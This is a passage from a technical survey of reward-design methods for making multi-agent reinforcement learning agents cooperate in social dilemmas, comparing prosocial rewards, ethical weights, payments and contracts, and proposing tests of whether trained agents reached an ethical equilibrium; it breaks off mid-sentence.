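Hughes and colleagues took a model of human fairness from economics, by Fehr and Schmidt, and adapted it to Markov games. An agent loses reward when others do better than it does, which the researchers compare to envy, and when it does better than others, which they compare to guilt. With N agents, agent i's reward is

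rᵢ − envy/(N − 1) × (sum of max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0)) − guilt/(N − 1) × (sum of max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0))

where "envy" and "guilt" are two fixed numbers and each sum runs over the other agents j. The best values they found were 5 for envy and 0.05 for guilt.

In a one-shot game, a guilt weight of 0.05 is too small to matter. Exploiting a cooperator in Game A would still yield 5 − 0.25 = 4.75, against 3 for cooperating. In a longer game, agents rarely collect apples at the same moment, so the method compares running totals of recent rewards, which fade over time. An agent is therefore penalized for the same lead at each step. If the total keeps 97% of its value from one step to the next, the penalties for a lead of one apple add up to 0.05 × 33 ≈ 1.7, ignoring discounting, which is more than the apple is worth.

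Guilt and envy worked in different games. In Cleanup, where some agents must leave the apples to clean a river, groups of five guilty agents did well, and envy did not help. In Harvest, where agents must avoid picking too much, guilt helped only slightly, but a single envious agent could keep the group's harvest sustainable by fining agents that overharvested. The fines cancelled out a large part of the group's gain. Delaying the guilt or envy signal removed its benefit. The researchers concluded that the signal works as an early warning, because it penalises a selfish act long before the apples run out.

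The envious agents also showed a problem with rewards that depend only on how outcomes compare. In a small test game, one agent had twice as many apples as the other, and the poorer agent could press a button to remove all the apples the richer one had not yet collected. Envious agents pressed it even though they gained no apples. Penalising agents for destroying another agent's food would avoid this problem.

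The guilty agents were easy to exploit, and Cleanup needed a group made up mostly of them. Games A and B suggest why. Whatever the weights on envy and guilt, an agent that cooperates with a defector gets nothing and also suffers envy, so defecting against a defector is always better and cooperation is never dominant. Enough guilt (0.4 in Game A, 0.25 in Game B) turns the games into Stag Hunts, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria.

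### Influence over other agents

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a method that didn't require agents to see each other's rewards. They rewarded an agent for changing what others do. The agent's total reward is a weighted sum of its own reward and an influence term. For agent k, that term is

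cₖ = sum over the other agents j of KL( p(aⱼ | aₖ, s) ‖ p(aⱼ | s) )

Here p(aⱼ | aₖ, s) is the distribution over agent j's actions given what agent k did, and p(aⱼ | s) is that distribution averaged over k's possible moves. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Suppose agent j can step left or right, and steps left with probability 0.9 after k's actual move but 0.5 on average over k's possible moves. Agent k's influence reward is then about 0.37. If k's move had no effect on j's probabilities, the reward would be 0.

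In one test, an agent could collect apples right away or first free another agent from a box. Agents trained on their own reward never opened the box, while those with the influence reward opened it in 88% of runs. In Cleanup, an influencing agent learned to move only when there were apples to collect, so its movement signaled to other agents whether apples had appeared outside their view.

Jaques and colleagues report the following group rewards, with the figures for inequity aversion taken from Hughes and colleagues:

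| Reward | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, using a learned model of the other agents | 392 | 588 |

Each version of influence beats the baseline in both games, but none beats inequity aversion in both. The scores come from the best settings the researchers found, with five training runs each. In Harvest, they left out runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because one fewer competitor raised the group's total.

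The influence reward doesn't depend on whether the influenced agent ends up better off. The researchers acknowledge that an agent might influence another without cooperating. The reward also adds nothing in the one-shot versions of Games A and B, where neither agent can react to the other's choice.

In a supplementary experiment, the same researchers trained agents on their own reward plus η times the sum of everyone else's, a version of the sharing method for five agents. The best value of η was 0.85 in both games. Group reward rose, but equality was extremely low. In Cleanup, the researchers found no solution with a group reward above 20 in which every agent earned something. A cleaner that receives 0.85 when another agent eats an apple loses little by never eating one itself.

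### A target for how rewards are divided

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent a preferred split between its own reward and others'. They borrowed the idea from psychology, where a person's social value orientation is a preference about how to divide resources. They express the split as an angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

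If an agent earns 3 while the others average 1, θ is about 18°. If all earn the same, it is 45°. Agent i's reward is

rᵢ − w × |target angle − θ|

where w sets how much the target matters. A target of 0° describes an individualist and 90° an altruist. The researchers call a 45° agent prosocial, but because θ measures only how rewards are divided, an equal split of very little satisfies such an agent as fully as an equal split of a lot. Against a defector in Game A, a 45° agent meets its target exactly by defecting, since both agents get 1, and misses it by cooperating. It therefore defects however large w is.

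The researchers trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches. Some populations had a single target. In others, each agent drew its target from a distribution around a chosen mean. The table gives group reward and equality, where 1 is perfect equality:

| Population | HarvestPatch reward | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup reward | Cleanup equality |
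|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The altruists did well as a group, but most of them gave up the apples and a few collected nearly all of them. Group reward alone hides this inequality, but median returns reflect it. Across all the populations, median returns were higher for mixed ones than for uniform ones, at 27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup.

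McKee and colleagues credit diversity, but their comparison doesn't isolate its effect. They didn't train a uniform population at 75°, so the best mixed populations may have done well because 75° is a good target. In HarvestPatch, mixed populations with a wider spread of targets had a higher median return when the mean target was high, but in Cleanup that effect was not statistically significant.

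Agents with higher targets behaved better by measures an ethical designer might choose. They left more of the last apples in a patch and cleaned more of the river. They learned to do both without being rewarded for either, which is the strongest evidence here that a designer can get good acts by specifying outcomes. The follow-up study *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) describes the effect of diverse targets on how agents cope with unfamiliar partners as still under-explored.

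### Principles from normative ethics

Recent work has tried to make the choice of outcome less arbitrary by taking it from moral philosophy. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025), in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, start from an agent that learns from its own reward r, and add a term F:

r′ = r + F

To compute F, the agent compares everyone's well-being before and after its action, using three principles. Utilitarianism measures total well-being, maximin the well-being of the worst-off agent, and egalitarianism how far agents are from equal shares. Each principle gives a positive signal if its measure improves and a negative one if it worsens, and F is the average of the three signals.

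In the test game, each agent can collect berries of only one colour, and some colours are scarcer than others. Agents can throw berries to one another, and an episode ends when all agents have died or after 200 steps. The table gives averages for the five kinds of society:

| Society | Inequality (Gini) | Berries of the worst-off | Total berries | Episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 0.43 | 2.06 | 69.1 | 95.1 |
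| Utilitarian | 0.48 | 1.96 | 77.1 | 100.6 |
| Maximin | 0.42 | 2.09 | 79.5 | 106.2 |
| Egalitarian | 0.38 | 3.23 | 65.8 | 94.8 |
| Combined | 0.37 | 2.81 | 78.6 | 106.9 |

The combined agents had the lowest inequality and the longest episodes, but egalitarian agents did more for the worst-off, and maximin agents gathered slightly more in total. The results are preliminary and have no margins of error, so a difference like 0.37 versus 0.38 means little. The larger gaps are more informative. Utilitarian agents gathered more than selfish ones but left the worst-off with slightly less, and egalitarian agents gathered less than selfish ones. Averaging the three principles avoided both problems in this game, though the designer still had to decide to weight them equally.

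### Acts or outcomes

The methods differ from ethical weights in several practical ways:

| | Prosocial rewards | Ethical weight |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer specifies | How much others' outcomes count, or influence over them | Which acts to penalise or praise |
| Who must accept the change | The owner of each prosocial agent | Everyone whose agent takes its reward from the environment |
| Information during play | Others' rewards, or their actions for social influence | The state and the agent's own action |
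| How researchers set the strength | By trying values and comparing results | By calculation in small games, by a search against reference agents in large ones |
| Does the incentive for an act depend on what others do at the same time? | Usually | No |
| Guarantee | Reaching the good equilibrium in two-agent Stag Hunts | A dominant ethical equilibrium, if the game meets the conditions |
| Largest test | Five agents at a time, from populations of 30, in versions of Harvest and Cleanup | Five agents in a donation-box game with more than 10⁶⁴ states, without the dominance guarantee |

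Who must accept the change depends partly on implementation. Both approaches add a term to an agent's reward, so an environment designer could also give each agent a share of the others' rewards if she could observe them, but often she can't. Hughes and colleagues note that privacy may keep the group's rewards hidden, and Jaques and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that agents can see them. Computing an ethical weight also requires each agent's individual reward, but only while the designer builds the environment. After that, no agent needs to see the others' rewards.

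The best case for prosocial rewards is a game where the right action depends on what the group still needs. In Cleanup, an agent rewarded for others' apples has a reason to clean when the river is dirty, and less reason when two others are already cleaning. A fixed reward for cleaning is the same in both cases. A reward that counts others' losses also covers many harms the designer didn't anticipate.

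Ethical rewards work better when an agent can raise the total reward by wronging someone. An agent that counts everyone's reward equally will steal from one agent whenever another gains more than the victim loses. A large enough penalty for stealing prevents this, whatever the gain. Ethical rewards are also easier to audit, since the designer can count how often agents break a rule. With prosocial rewards, she has to judge whether a high total came from fair behaviour, and the altruistic agents in McKee and colleagues' work show that it can easily come from unfair behaviour.

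The proofs favour ethical weights less than the table suggests. The donation-box game only roughly meets the condition of Theorem 1, and the larger experiments aren't designed to achieve dominance. Peysakhovich and Lerer's theorem covers only two-agent Stag Hunts, but its conditions are easy to check. Ethical weights have the stronger case when each agent can act ethically without others' help, as with not stealing. When a good result depends on how many agents help, the condition of Theorem 1 is likely to fail, and prosocial rewards have been tried on harder examples.

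No published experiment seems to compare the two approaches directly. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, a review of work published before January 2024, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) found that researchers generally compared ethical methods with baselines that had no ethics, not with alternative methods. They attribute this to a lack of shared benchmarks. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues compared their designed environments with individual reward alone and with lexicographic agents, which rank the two rewards themselves, but not with a prosocial reward.

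The two approaches should produce different behaviour in the donation-box game, which makes it a natural place to compare them. Suppose the designer drops the ethical reward and agent 2 instead adds a times agent 1's reward to its own. If agent 1 takes a donated apple one step later and earns a point for it, the apple is worth 0.8a to agent 2, which lost 1 by giving it, so that point alone justifies donating only if a is above 1.25. If agent 1 is one apple short of survival, the donation also ends its penalty of 1 per step, so a smaller a may be enough. If agent 1 is nine apples short, that relief is so far off that discounting makes it nearly worthless. A moderately prosocial agent might therefore start donating only when its partner was close to survival and stop once the partner was safe, whereas the agents with an ethical weight kept filling the box after both had enough.

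## Using payments or contracts instead of a fixed weight

A designer can promise payments that depend on everyone's actions, or let the agents pay one another, instead of using an ethical weight. These arrangements differ in who pays and in whether they make good behaviour a dominant strategy or only an equilibrium.

### Promises that may never come due

In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) consider an outside party who can influence agents only by promising payments that depend on the actions they choose. She cannot change the rules, forbid actions or fine anyone, but the agents trust her to pay. She assumes only that they avoid weakly dominated strategies. A k-implementation is a set of promises that leads such agents to the outcome she wants and costs her at most k.

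In their example, two agents each choose a fast or a slow service provider. An agent alone on the fast one gets 6, and an agent alone on the slow one gets 4. Sharing a provider halves these payoffs. The outside party wants the agents to separate, so she promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast provider, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one:

| | Agent 2 chooses fast | Agent 2 chooses slow |
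|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses fast | 3 + 10, 3 | 6, 4 |
| Agent 1 chooses slow | 4, 6 | 2, 2 + 10 |

The fast provider is now the dominant choice for agent 1, and the slow one for agent 2, so they choose different providers and she pays nothing. Promising 1 to agent 1 and 4 to agent 2 would be enough.

For a single target outcome z, the lowest price is

k(z) = sum over the agents i of the most that agent i could gain by departing alone from z

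Promises to pay for other outcomes cost nothing if the agents reach z, so an outcome has a price of zero exactly when it is already a Nash equilibrium. In a Stag Hunt, for example, promising slightly more than the fear payoff to any agent that hunts alone makes hunting dominant. No agent then hunts alone, so the promise is never paid.

In Game A, each agent gains 2 by exploiting a cooperator, so the outside party must pay 4 in total for mutual cooperation. In Game B, each agent gains 1, so she must pay 2. She must also promise at least 2 to an agent that cooperates with a defector in Game B, but she doesn't pay this when both cooperate. An ethical reward of 1 for cooperating would need a weight of 2 in Game B and would pay out 4 when both cooperate. It costs more because it depends only on the state and the agent's own action, so it must pay 2 whether the other agent cooperates or defects.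 A penalty for defecting would avoid this cost, but the outside party would need the power to fine the agents.

The outside party pays nothing once the agents have settled down, but agents that learn by trial and error reach other outcomes first, and she may have to pay in those rounds. If both agents choose providers at random at first, the two promises of 10 cost her an average of 5 per round during that period, and the smallest sufficient promises cost her 1.25.

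The formula also applies to one-shot games with known payoffs. A designer could treat each policy in a Markov game as one strategy, but she would have to observe whole policies. Monderer and Tennenholtz think this is realistic for a system administrator who can read the algorithms that users submit. They also prove that the problem becomes NP-hard if the designer would accept any outcome in a given set, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

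### How much of the total each agent must receive

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, add a share of the group's total payoff to each agent's own payoff:

own payoff + α × total payoff of all agents

The selfishness level is the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest possible total is a Nash equilibrium. It equals an agent's gain from a deviation divided by the resulting loss in the total. In Game A, an agent gains 2 by exploiting a cooperator and the total falls from 6 to 5, so the level is 2. In Game B, the gain is 1 and the total falls from 6 to 4, so the level is 0.5.

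Group size can matter too. Suppose contributions to a common pot double before the players share them equally. The selfishness level rises from 0.5 with four players to 0.8 with ten, because each contributor gets back a smaller part of what it gave. In one version of the tragedy of the commons, in which players overuse a shared resource, the level is infinite, meaning that no share of the total payoff, however large, makes the best outcome an equilibrium.

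If an outside party paid these shares, she would pay 24 in Game A when both agents cooperate, six times the price of a k-implementation. But Apt and Schäfer show that she can scale the new payoffs down to add up to the original total, so no new money is needed. In Game A, each agent then keeps 60% of its own payoff and gets 40% of the other's.

The selfishness level guarantees only that at least one good equilibrium exists. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium in Game B at α = 0.5, and raising α doesn't change that. Against a defector, the total is 4 whether an agent cooperates or defects, so the bonus is the same either way.

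### Transfers agreed in advance

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, require dominance instead. Before play begins, n agents agree that each will keep a share s of its reward and divide the rest equally among the others. Agent i then receives

s × rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (sum of the other agents' rewards)

The formula resembles the one for prosocial rewards in the last section, but here the agents actually transfer reward to each other. The self-interest level is the largest s at which cooperating is dominant, so a high level means the agents need to share little of their reward. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the level is 3/4.

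Game A gives 3/5, which is equivalent to the earlier threshold for prosocial rewards, a = 2/3. In Game B, cooperating with a defector doesn't raise the total, so the game falls outside the researchers' definition of a social dilemma, and even an equal split produces only a tie.

Equal sharing can make agents give away more reward than is needed to motivate cooperation. In one of the researchers' games, three agents sit in a circle, and each can give up 1 to provide 3 to its neighbour on one side. Under equal sharing, each agent can keep only 3/5 of its reward. If it transfers reward only to the neighbour whose cooperation benefits it, it can keep 3/4. A linear program finds the best set of transfers, but the number of constraints grows quickly with the number of agents, reaching about 10.5 million for 20 agents with two actions each.

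The agents make all the payments themselves, so they need a common currency, a binding agreement and a reason to sign it. In Chicken, an agent that expects the other to cooperate without an agreement has no reason to sign one, because it can get 4 by exploiting the other agent but only 3 under the agreement.

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimates the level for Markov games by training agents. The researchers first trained agents on their own rewards, adding players one at a time, and then lowered s in steps until the group's total reward stopped improving significantly. In Commons Harvest with seven agents, the average total was 295 at s = 0.33 and 540 at s = 0.29, so they put the self-interest level between 0.29 and 0.33. In Clean Up, it was between 0.25 and 0.29. At s = 0.29, an agent counts its own apple about two and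 a half times as much as another agent's.

After training with shared rewards in Clean Up, one agent cleaned full-time. It picked no apples, and its only reward was its share of the other agents' rewards.

The estimates come from five training runs with a fixed amount of training at each step. The agents at lower values of s had also trained for longer, so part of the improvement could come from the extra training. In a separate test, however, agents trained at the estimated level learned to cooperate, while agents that kept all of their own reward did not.

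### A planner that learns what to pay

The methods so far require the designer to know the payoffs. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) trained a planning agent to find the payments itself. It observes the players' actions and gives each player a reward or a punishment of up to 3 to raise the players' total payoff.

A payment affects that total only by changing what the players learn, so the planner looks one learning step ahead. It estimates how a payment would change each player's next policy update and how that update would change the total, then adjusts its payments in the direction that improves the total. Its objective also includes a small cost for making payments.

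The researchers tested it on three games with two simple learners, each of which began by cooperating 25% of the time. Mutual cooperation paid 3 each and mutual defection 1 each in all three. After 4,000 episodes, they switched the planner off and continued training for another 4,000. The table gives the probability that both players cooperated, averaged over ten runs:

| Game | Never any planner | Planner on | After switching it off |
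|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag Hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

After the payments stopped, cooperation lasted only in Stag Hunt, where it is an equilibrium even without them. It collapsed in the prisoner's dilemma, and in Chicken the result varied widely between runs. A temporary payment can move learners from a bad equilibrium to a good one, but it can't keep them at an outcome that isn't an equilibrium.

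The continuing cost can still be small. The planner in the prisoner's dilemma first rewarded cooperation, which cost little because cooperation was rare. Once the players cooperated most of the time, it switched to punishing defection, and the payments fell towards zero. The saving is the same as in k-implementation, except that this planner can also punish.

The planner did worse when it had to estimate the players' values from samples of play. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation fell to 61.3% and the average payment per round rose from 0.77 to 3.31. In Chicken, mutual cooperation fell to 52.2% and the average payment rose from 0.41 to 2.65. Stag Hunt was less affected, with 96.0% mutual cooperation.

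When the planner could only move reward from one player to the other, cooperation in Stag Hunt averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 45 points, so some runs probably failed completely. Redistribution can't make mutual hunting more attractive or mutual foraging less so, as Baumann and colleagues suggest, but it can change the payoffs when only one player hunts. In their game, the forager then gets 2 and the hunter gets 0. Moving slightly more than 1 from the forager to the hunter would make hunting dominant, so the failures come from what the planner learned rather than from a limit on redistribution.

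### Steering learners to an equilibrium

Garrido-Merchán cites two results to explain why learners may need such help. No learning rule that adjusts each agent without using the others' payoffs is guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium in every game. When a game has several equilibria, noisy independent learners tend to settle on the one that is safer for an agent unsure of what the others will do, even if another would give everyone a higher payoff.

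Willis and colleagues also trained agents that had learned the game alone and had never met other players. These agents learned to cooperate even when s was slightly above the estimated level, though more slowly. Agents that had already learned to be selfish together had to share more before they changed. A designer may therefore need a stronger incentive to steer established agents than new ones.

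The designer could combine temporary payments with a small ethical weight. In Game B, a weight of 1.1 makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium, and she could withdraw the payments once they have led the agents to it. But at that weight, cooperating is worthwhile only if the other agent cooperates at least 90% of the time, so a modest rate of random moves could end the cooperation.

### Agents that pay one another

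The simplest way to let agents pay each other is gifting, where each agent has an extra action that gives some of its reward to another. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell note in *Get It in Writing* (2022) that gifting cannot change a game's Nash equilibria. A gift reduces the giver's reward, so a selfish agent gives only if it expects this to change what the others do.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, studied agents that learn to reward others. In the game Cleanup, the agents divided into harvesters and cleaners, and by the end of training payments went only from harvesters to cleaners. When the researchers paired a harvester with scripted agents at several points in training, it paid significantly more to an agent that cleaned waste than to one that fired the cleaning beam and missed. The payments could last if the agents kept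 exploring enough that a lapse in cooperation remained possible. The agents fund the payments themselves, but nothing obliges a harvester to keep paying.

Christoffersen and colleagues add a stage before the game in which one agent proposes a formal contract and every other agent can veto it. The contract specifies transfers between agents for each state and combination of actions, and can include a payment on signing. If any agent vetoes it, they all play the original game. If all accept, the transfers happen automatically, so no agent can break the contract.

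In one prisoner's dilemma, both agents get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Under a contract that makes a lone defector pay the cooperator 1.5, both get −1.5 in that case. Cooperating is then dominant, and both agents sign because they get −1 with the contract and −2 without it.

A transfer of x from a defector to a cooperator has the same effect as an ethical weight here. It lowers the payoff from exploiting a cooperator by x and raises the payoff from cooperating with a defector by x. Games A and B each need a transfer of 2, equal to the weight that makes cooperation dominant, but neither agent pays when both cooperate.

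The main theorem is that in any Markov game where all agents see the full state, every subgame-perfect equilibrium has the highest possible total reward if the agents can choose from a rich enough set of contracts. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is one in which no agent could gain by changing its strategy, starting from any state, which rules out empty threats. The contracts must allow transfers as large as the biggest single reward divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. When γ = 0.8, this is five times the biggest single reward.

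The theorem does not guarantee a fair division of the gain. The proposer can keep all of it and leave the others only as well off as they would be without a contract. In Game A, the proposer could demand a payment of 2 on signing. It would then end with 5 and the other agent with 1, which is what the other agent would get from mutual defection.

The researchers also trained groups of two, four and eight agents on versions of Harvest, Cleanup and other games. They report that their training method performed nearly as well as a single controller that chose all the agents' actions, and sometimes better. No contract can beat the joint optimum, so in those cases the controller had not learned the best policy.

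### When a fixed weight is the better choice

The table compares the methods that have a formula. It gives the outside money spent in each round once both agents cooperate, at the smallest sufficient incentive:

| Method | Game A | Game B | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical weight on a reward for cooperating | 4 | 4 | Cooperating is dominant |
| Ethical weight on a penalty for defecting | 0 | 0 | Cooperating is dominant |
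| k-implementation | 4 | 2 | Cooperating is dominant |
| Selfishness level, unscaled | 24 | 6 | Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium |
| Agreed transfers | 0 | 0 | Cooperating is dominant in A, a tie in B |
| Formal contract | 0 | 0 | Every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the total |

Because of these costs, a platform that pays real participants has a reason to prefer penalties, conditional promises or contracts. A fixed weight is simpler in a simulator, where rewards cost nothing.

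The choice also depends on what the designer knows. To use a k-implementation, she must know the agents' payoffs, as she must to set an ethical weight, and she must also be able to observe everyone's actions. Contracts require the least from the designer because the agents work out the terms, but they require more from the agents, and someone must enforce the agreement. A planner can start without a computed weight, though its results with estimated values show how much worse it performs when its information is poor.

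A weight that makes ethical behaviour strictly dominant needs no adjustment while the agents learn, though it can become too small if their preferences or opportunities change. A planner could respond to such changes, but the learners in its tests followed their immediate rewards. A far-sighted agent might notice that the planner pays for cooperation only when cooperation is rare, and misbehave so that the payments continue.

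These methods differ most in their targets. Contracts, transfers and the planner are all meant to maximize total reward, so, like prosocial rewards, they can't rule out a theft that raises the total. An outside party can use k-implementation to enforce an ethical rule because she can target any outcome, but she has to specify which combinations of actions are ethical.

In the donation-box game, the quick agent would veto any contract that didn't compensate it for its donations, so the slow agent would have to give up some of its own reward to be rescued. An ethical weight avoids this because the designer rewards the quick agent for donating.

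## Testing whether trained agents reached an ethical equilibrium

Theorem 1 gives conditions under which some weight makes ethical behaviour dominant, but it does not guarantee that a learning algorithm will find that behaviour. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* explains that a single agent in a correctly weighted environment behaves ethically once its policy approximates the optimal one well enough. With several agents, the designer also has to show that each policy is a best response to the others, and that the equilibrium they reached is the ethical one.

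The published experiments on ethical embedding report survival, the state of the donation box and average returns, and the stopping rule for large games compares such returns with those of a reference group. All these figures could look good even if one agent could still gain by misbehaving alone. To check for this, the designer has to change one agent's policy, its partners or the weight.

### What independent learners are likely to reach

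When agents play a one-shot game repeatedly and cooperation strictly dominates defection, we can bound how often a learner defects. Suppose defecting yields a payoff at least m lower than cooperating, whatever the other agent does. Each defection then lowers the learner's total payoff by at least m compared with constant cooperation. If after T rounds its total payoff is at most R below that of constant cooperation, it has defected at most R/m times. No-regret algorithms keep R growing more slowly than T, so the share of rounds in which they defect approaches zero.

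The number of defections a given shortfall allows depends heavily on the margin m. In Game A with a penalty of 1 for defecting, m is 0.1 at a weight of 2.1 and 1 at a weight of 3. A shortfall of 100 after 10,000 rounds therefore allows up to 1,000 defections at the lower weight but only 100 at the higher one.

Ordinary Q-learning has no such bound. With the weight of 2.1 again and a partner that means to cooperate but defects by accident 5% of the time, cooperating earns 2.85 on average and defecting earns 2.70. Suppose the learner moves its estimate for an action 5% of the way towards each new payoff, the final learning rate in the two-agent donation-box game. If it tries both actions equally often, its estimate for defecting will be higher than its estimate for cooperating roughly a fifth of the time. A wider margin, a smaller final learning rate or more careful averaging would help.

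The bound doesn't carry over directly to Markov games, where each action also changes the state in which the next choice takes place.

Without a dominant policy, learners may not settle. Garrido-Merchán describes a best response as greedy policy improvement, and a Nash equilibrium as a fixed point of all the agents improving at once. Agents that reach a fixed point stay there, but they may never reach one. In Game A at a weight of 1.5, the best reply to a cooperator is to defect (3.5 against 3), and the best reply to a defector is to cooperate (0 against −0.5). If both agents start by cooperating and always switch to their best replies at the same moment, they will alternate forever between both defecting and both cooperating. Real learners change gradually and at random, so one of them would probably end up exploiting the other. But a designer who tests only the last policy in a run could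 still happen to test a pair while both are cooperating, so she should test several policies from late in training.

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues rely on the past success of multi-agent deep learning in complex cooperative games. But Garrido-Merchán notes that when all agents share one payoff, the remaining difficulty is getting them to select the same optimum. Agents in the donation-box game compete for apples, so success in cooperative games is only weak evidence about them.

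### Retraining one agent at a time

A deviation test checks directly whether an agent could do better by changing its policy alone:

1. Train the group at weight w, freeze all the policies, and measure each agent's individual and ethical return.
2. Unfreeze agent i and retrain it on the combined reward, while the others keep their frozen policies. Do this once from its current policy and once from scratch.
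3. Test the new policy on fresh episodes with the same partners. Record the individual return it gained, G, and the ethical return it lost, L. Its total gain is G − wL.
4. Retrain agent i again, this time on the ethical reward alone, and record how far its ethical return rises.
5. Repeat for each agent, with several random seeds and at least two kinds of learning algorithm, and keep the largest gain found for each agent.

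The fourth step is necessary because an unethical equilibrium passes the other steps. In Game B at a weight of 1.1, for instance, two defectors are in equilibrium because neither gains by cooperating alone.

| Total gain on the combined reward | Change in ethical return | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Falls | The weight is too low against these partners; it must be at least G/L |
| Positive | Stays level or rises | The agent had not finished learning |
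| None | Rises when the agent trains on ethical reward alone | The group is in an equilibrium, but an unethical one |
| None | Doesn't rise even then | The group is consistent with an ethical equilibrium |

In Game A at a weight of 1.9, the test on two cooperators finds G = 2 and L = 1, which gives a total gain of 0.1 and the correct threshold of 2. The 2024 formula for large games couldn't do this reliably because it compared an agent's returns in two different groups. The test keeps the partners the same in both measurements, so the difference comes from the agent itself.

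The same test could show why, in the 2025 game with four efficient agents, the one inefficient agent earned much less individual reward than in the reference group. The researchers believe its partners left it too few apples. If the agent recovered much of the lost reward when retrained against its frozen partners, it had instead learned badly; otherwise, the researchers are right.

A positive gain disproves the equilibrium (up to measurement error), but finding no gain is weaker evidence, since the retraining may have failed. The designer can check the test by running it where she knows the answer. At a weight of 1, an agent gives up 1 when it donates and gets back only 0.7, so an agent that retrains against a generous group should learn to stop donating. If the test finds no gain there, then finding none at a weight of 2.5 is little evidence of an equilibrium.

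Noise also limits how small a gain the test can detect. In the same game, an efficient agent's individual return had a reported spread of about 10 points. With that spread, comparing two sets of 2,000 test episodes can detect a gain of roughly 0.7, while comparing two sets of 50 would miss anything much below 4. Because the designer keeps the largest of many noisy gains, she should measure the policy that produced it again on new episodes.

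The test requires a lot of compute. With five agents, three seeds, two algorithms and two starting points, it takes 60 retraining runs on the combined reward. At 70 million steps each, the average for a search run, that is 4.2 billion steps, more than eight times as many as designing the environment took. Testing only one efficient and one inefficient agent would reduce the number of runs to 24.

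### Changing the partners

The deviation test covers only the partners that an agent trained with, so at best it supports a Nash equilibrium, not dominance. No experiment can try every possible partner, but the designer can repeat the test with difficult ones:

- agents trained at a weight of 0
- scripted agents that never donate, or that empty the box whenever they can
- agents from other training runs, which may have settled on different habits

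Melting Pot's test scenarios also use unfamiliar partners. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues trained new agents for their final test, but each played only with the group it had trained in.

Raw ethical returns are misleading here. If nobody takes apples from a box that holds 5, an agent can earn the 0.7 reward for donating at most five times, or 3.5 before discounting. If its partner loots the box, there is always room for the agent to donate another surplus apple and earn another 0.7. The agent's ethical return is therefore highest with the worst partner. The designer should compare the agent's return with the best ethical return that a retrained agent can get beside the same partner.

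In the two-agent game, however, a looter can take only a generous agent's surplus, because the reward for donating starts at the eleventh apple.

An agent may also behave badly because it rarely met the new situation in training. A well-trained partner seldom empties the box when it has plenty, so an agent's estimates for an empty box late in the game may come from early, random exploration. If retraining against the looter restores good behaviour, the weight was adequate and the training was too narrow. If the agent still gains by misbehaving after retraining, the weight is too low for that partner.

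### Changing the weight

In theory, the best policy stops changing once the weight passes the threshold, at least in games that meet the condition of Theorem 1. A plot of returns against the weight should therefore rise in steps and then stay flat. The designer can test this prediction by training groups at, say, 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1.1, 1.5 and 2 times her chosen weight, with several seeds at each, and plotting the returns.

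If ethical return drops at weights just below the chosen one, the chosen weight has little margin. If ethical return stays flat at much lower weights, the search probably stopped at a higher weight than necessary.

At high weights, individual return may fall while ethical return barely changes, as Mayoral-Macau and colleagues found in their donation-box games at weights of 5 and above. The likely cause is learning error, which grows with the size of the reward. At a weight of 2.6, a donation is worth 0.82 in total, so a 10% error in estimating it is about 0.08. At a weight of 10, a donation is worth 6, so the same relative error is 0.6, more than half the value of an apple. An error that large can easily lead agents to misjudge whether an apple is worth a detour.

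When a game has a second equilibrium, some seeds can end with every agent surviving and others with several starving. The deviation test finds no gain in either kind of run, and the average across seeds describes neither, so the designer should plot each seed separately. She can also train two groups at the same weight, one from scratch and one starting from policies trained at a weight of 0. If both groups have stopped changing and still behave differently, the game probably has at least two stable outcomes, and the good result depends on the policies the agents started with.

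### Collecting ethical reward for nothing

Agents optimize a badly written ethical reward just as they would a good one, so a high ethical return may come from an act that helps nobody. In the donation-box game, agents might earn such a return by moving the same apple in and out of the box, as described earlier.

The published rules of the two-agent game make this unprofitable. An agent with 11 apples donates one and holds 10. Taking the apple back now costs it the weight, 2.6, because the penalty for taking starts at 10 apples. Donating it again one step later is worth 0.8 × 0.82 = 0.66. The extra round loses 1.94, or 0.94 if the agent earns a point for an apple from the box, which the rules leave unclear. For a general weight w, and counting that point, the round is worth

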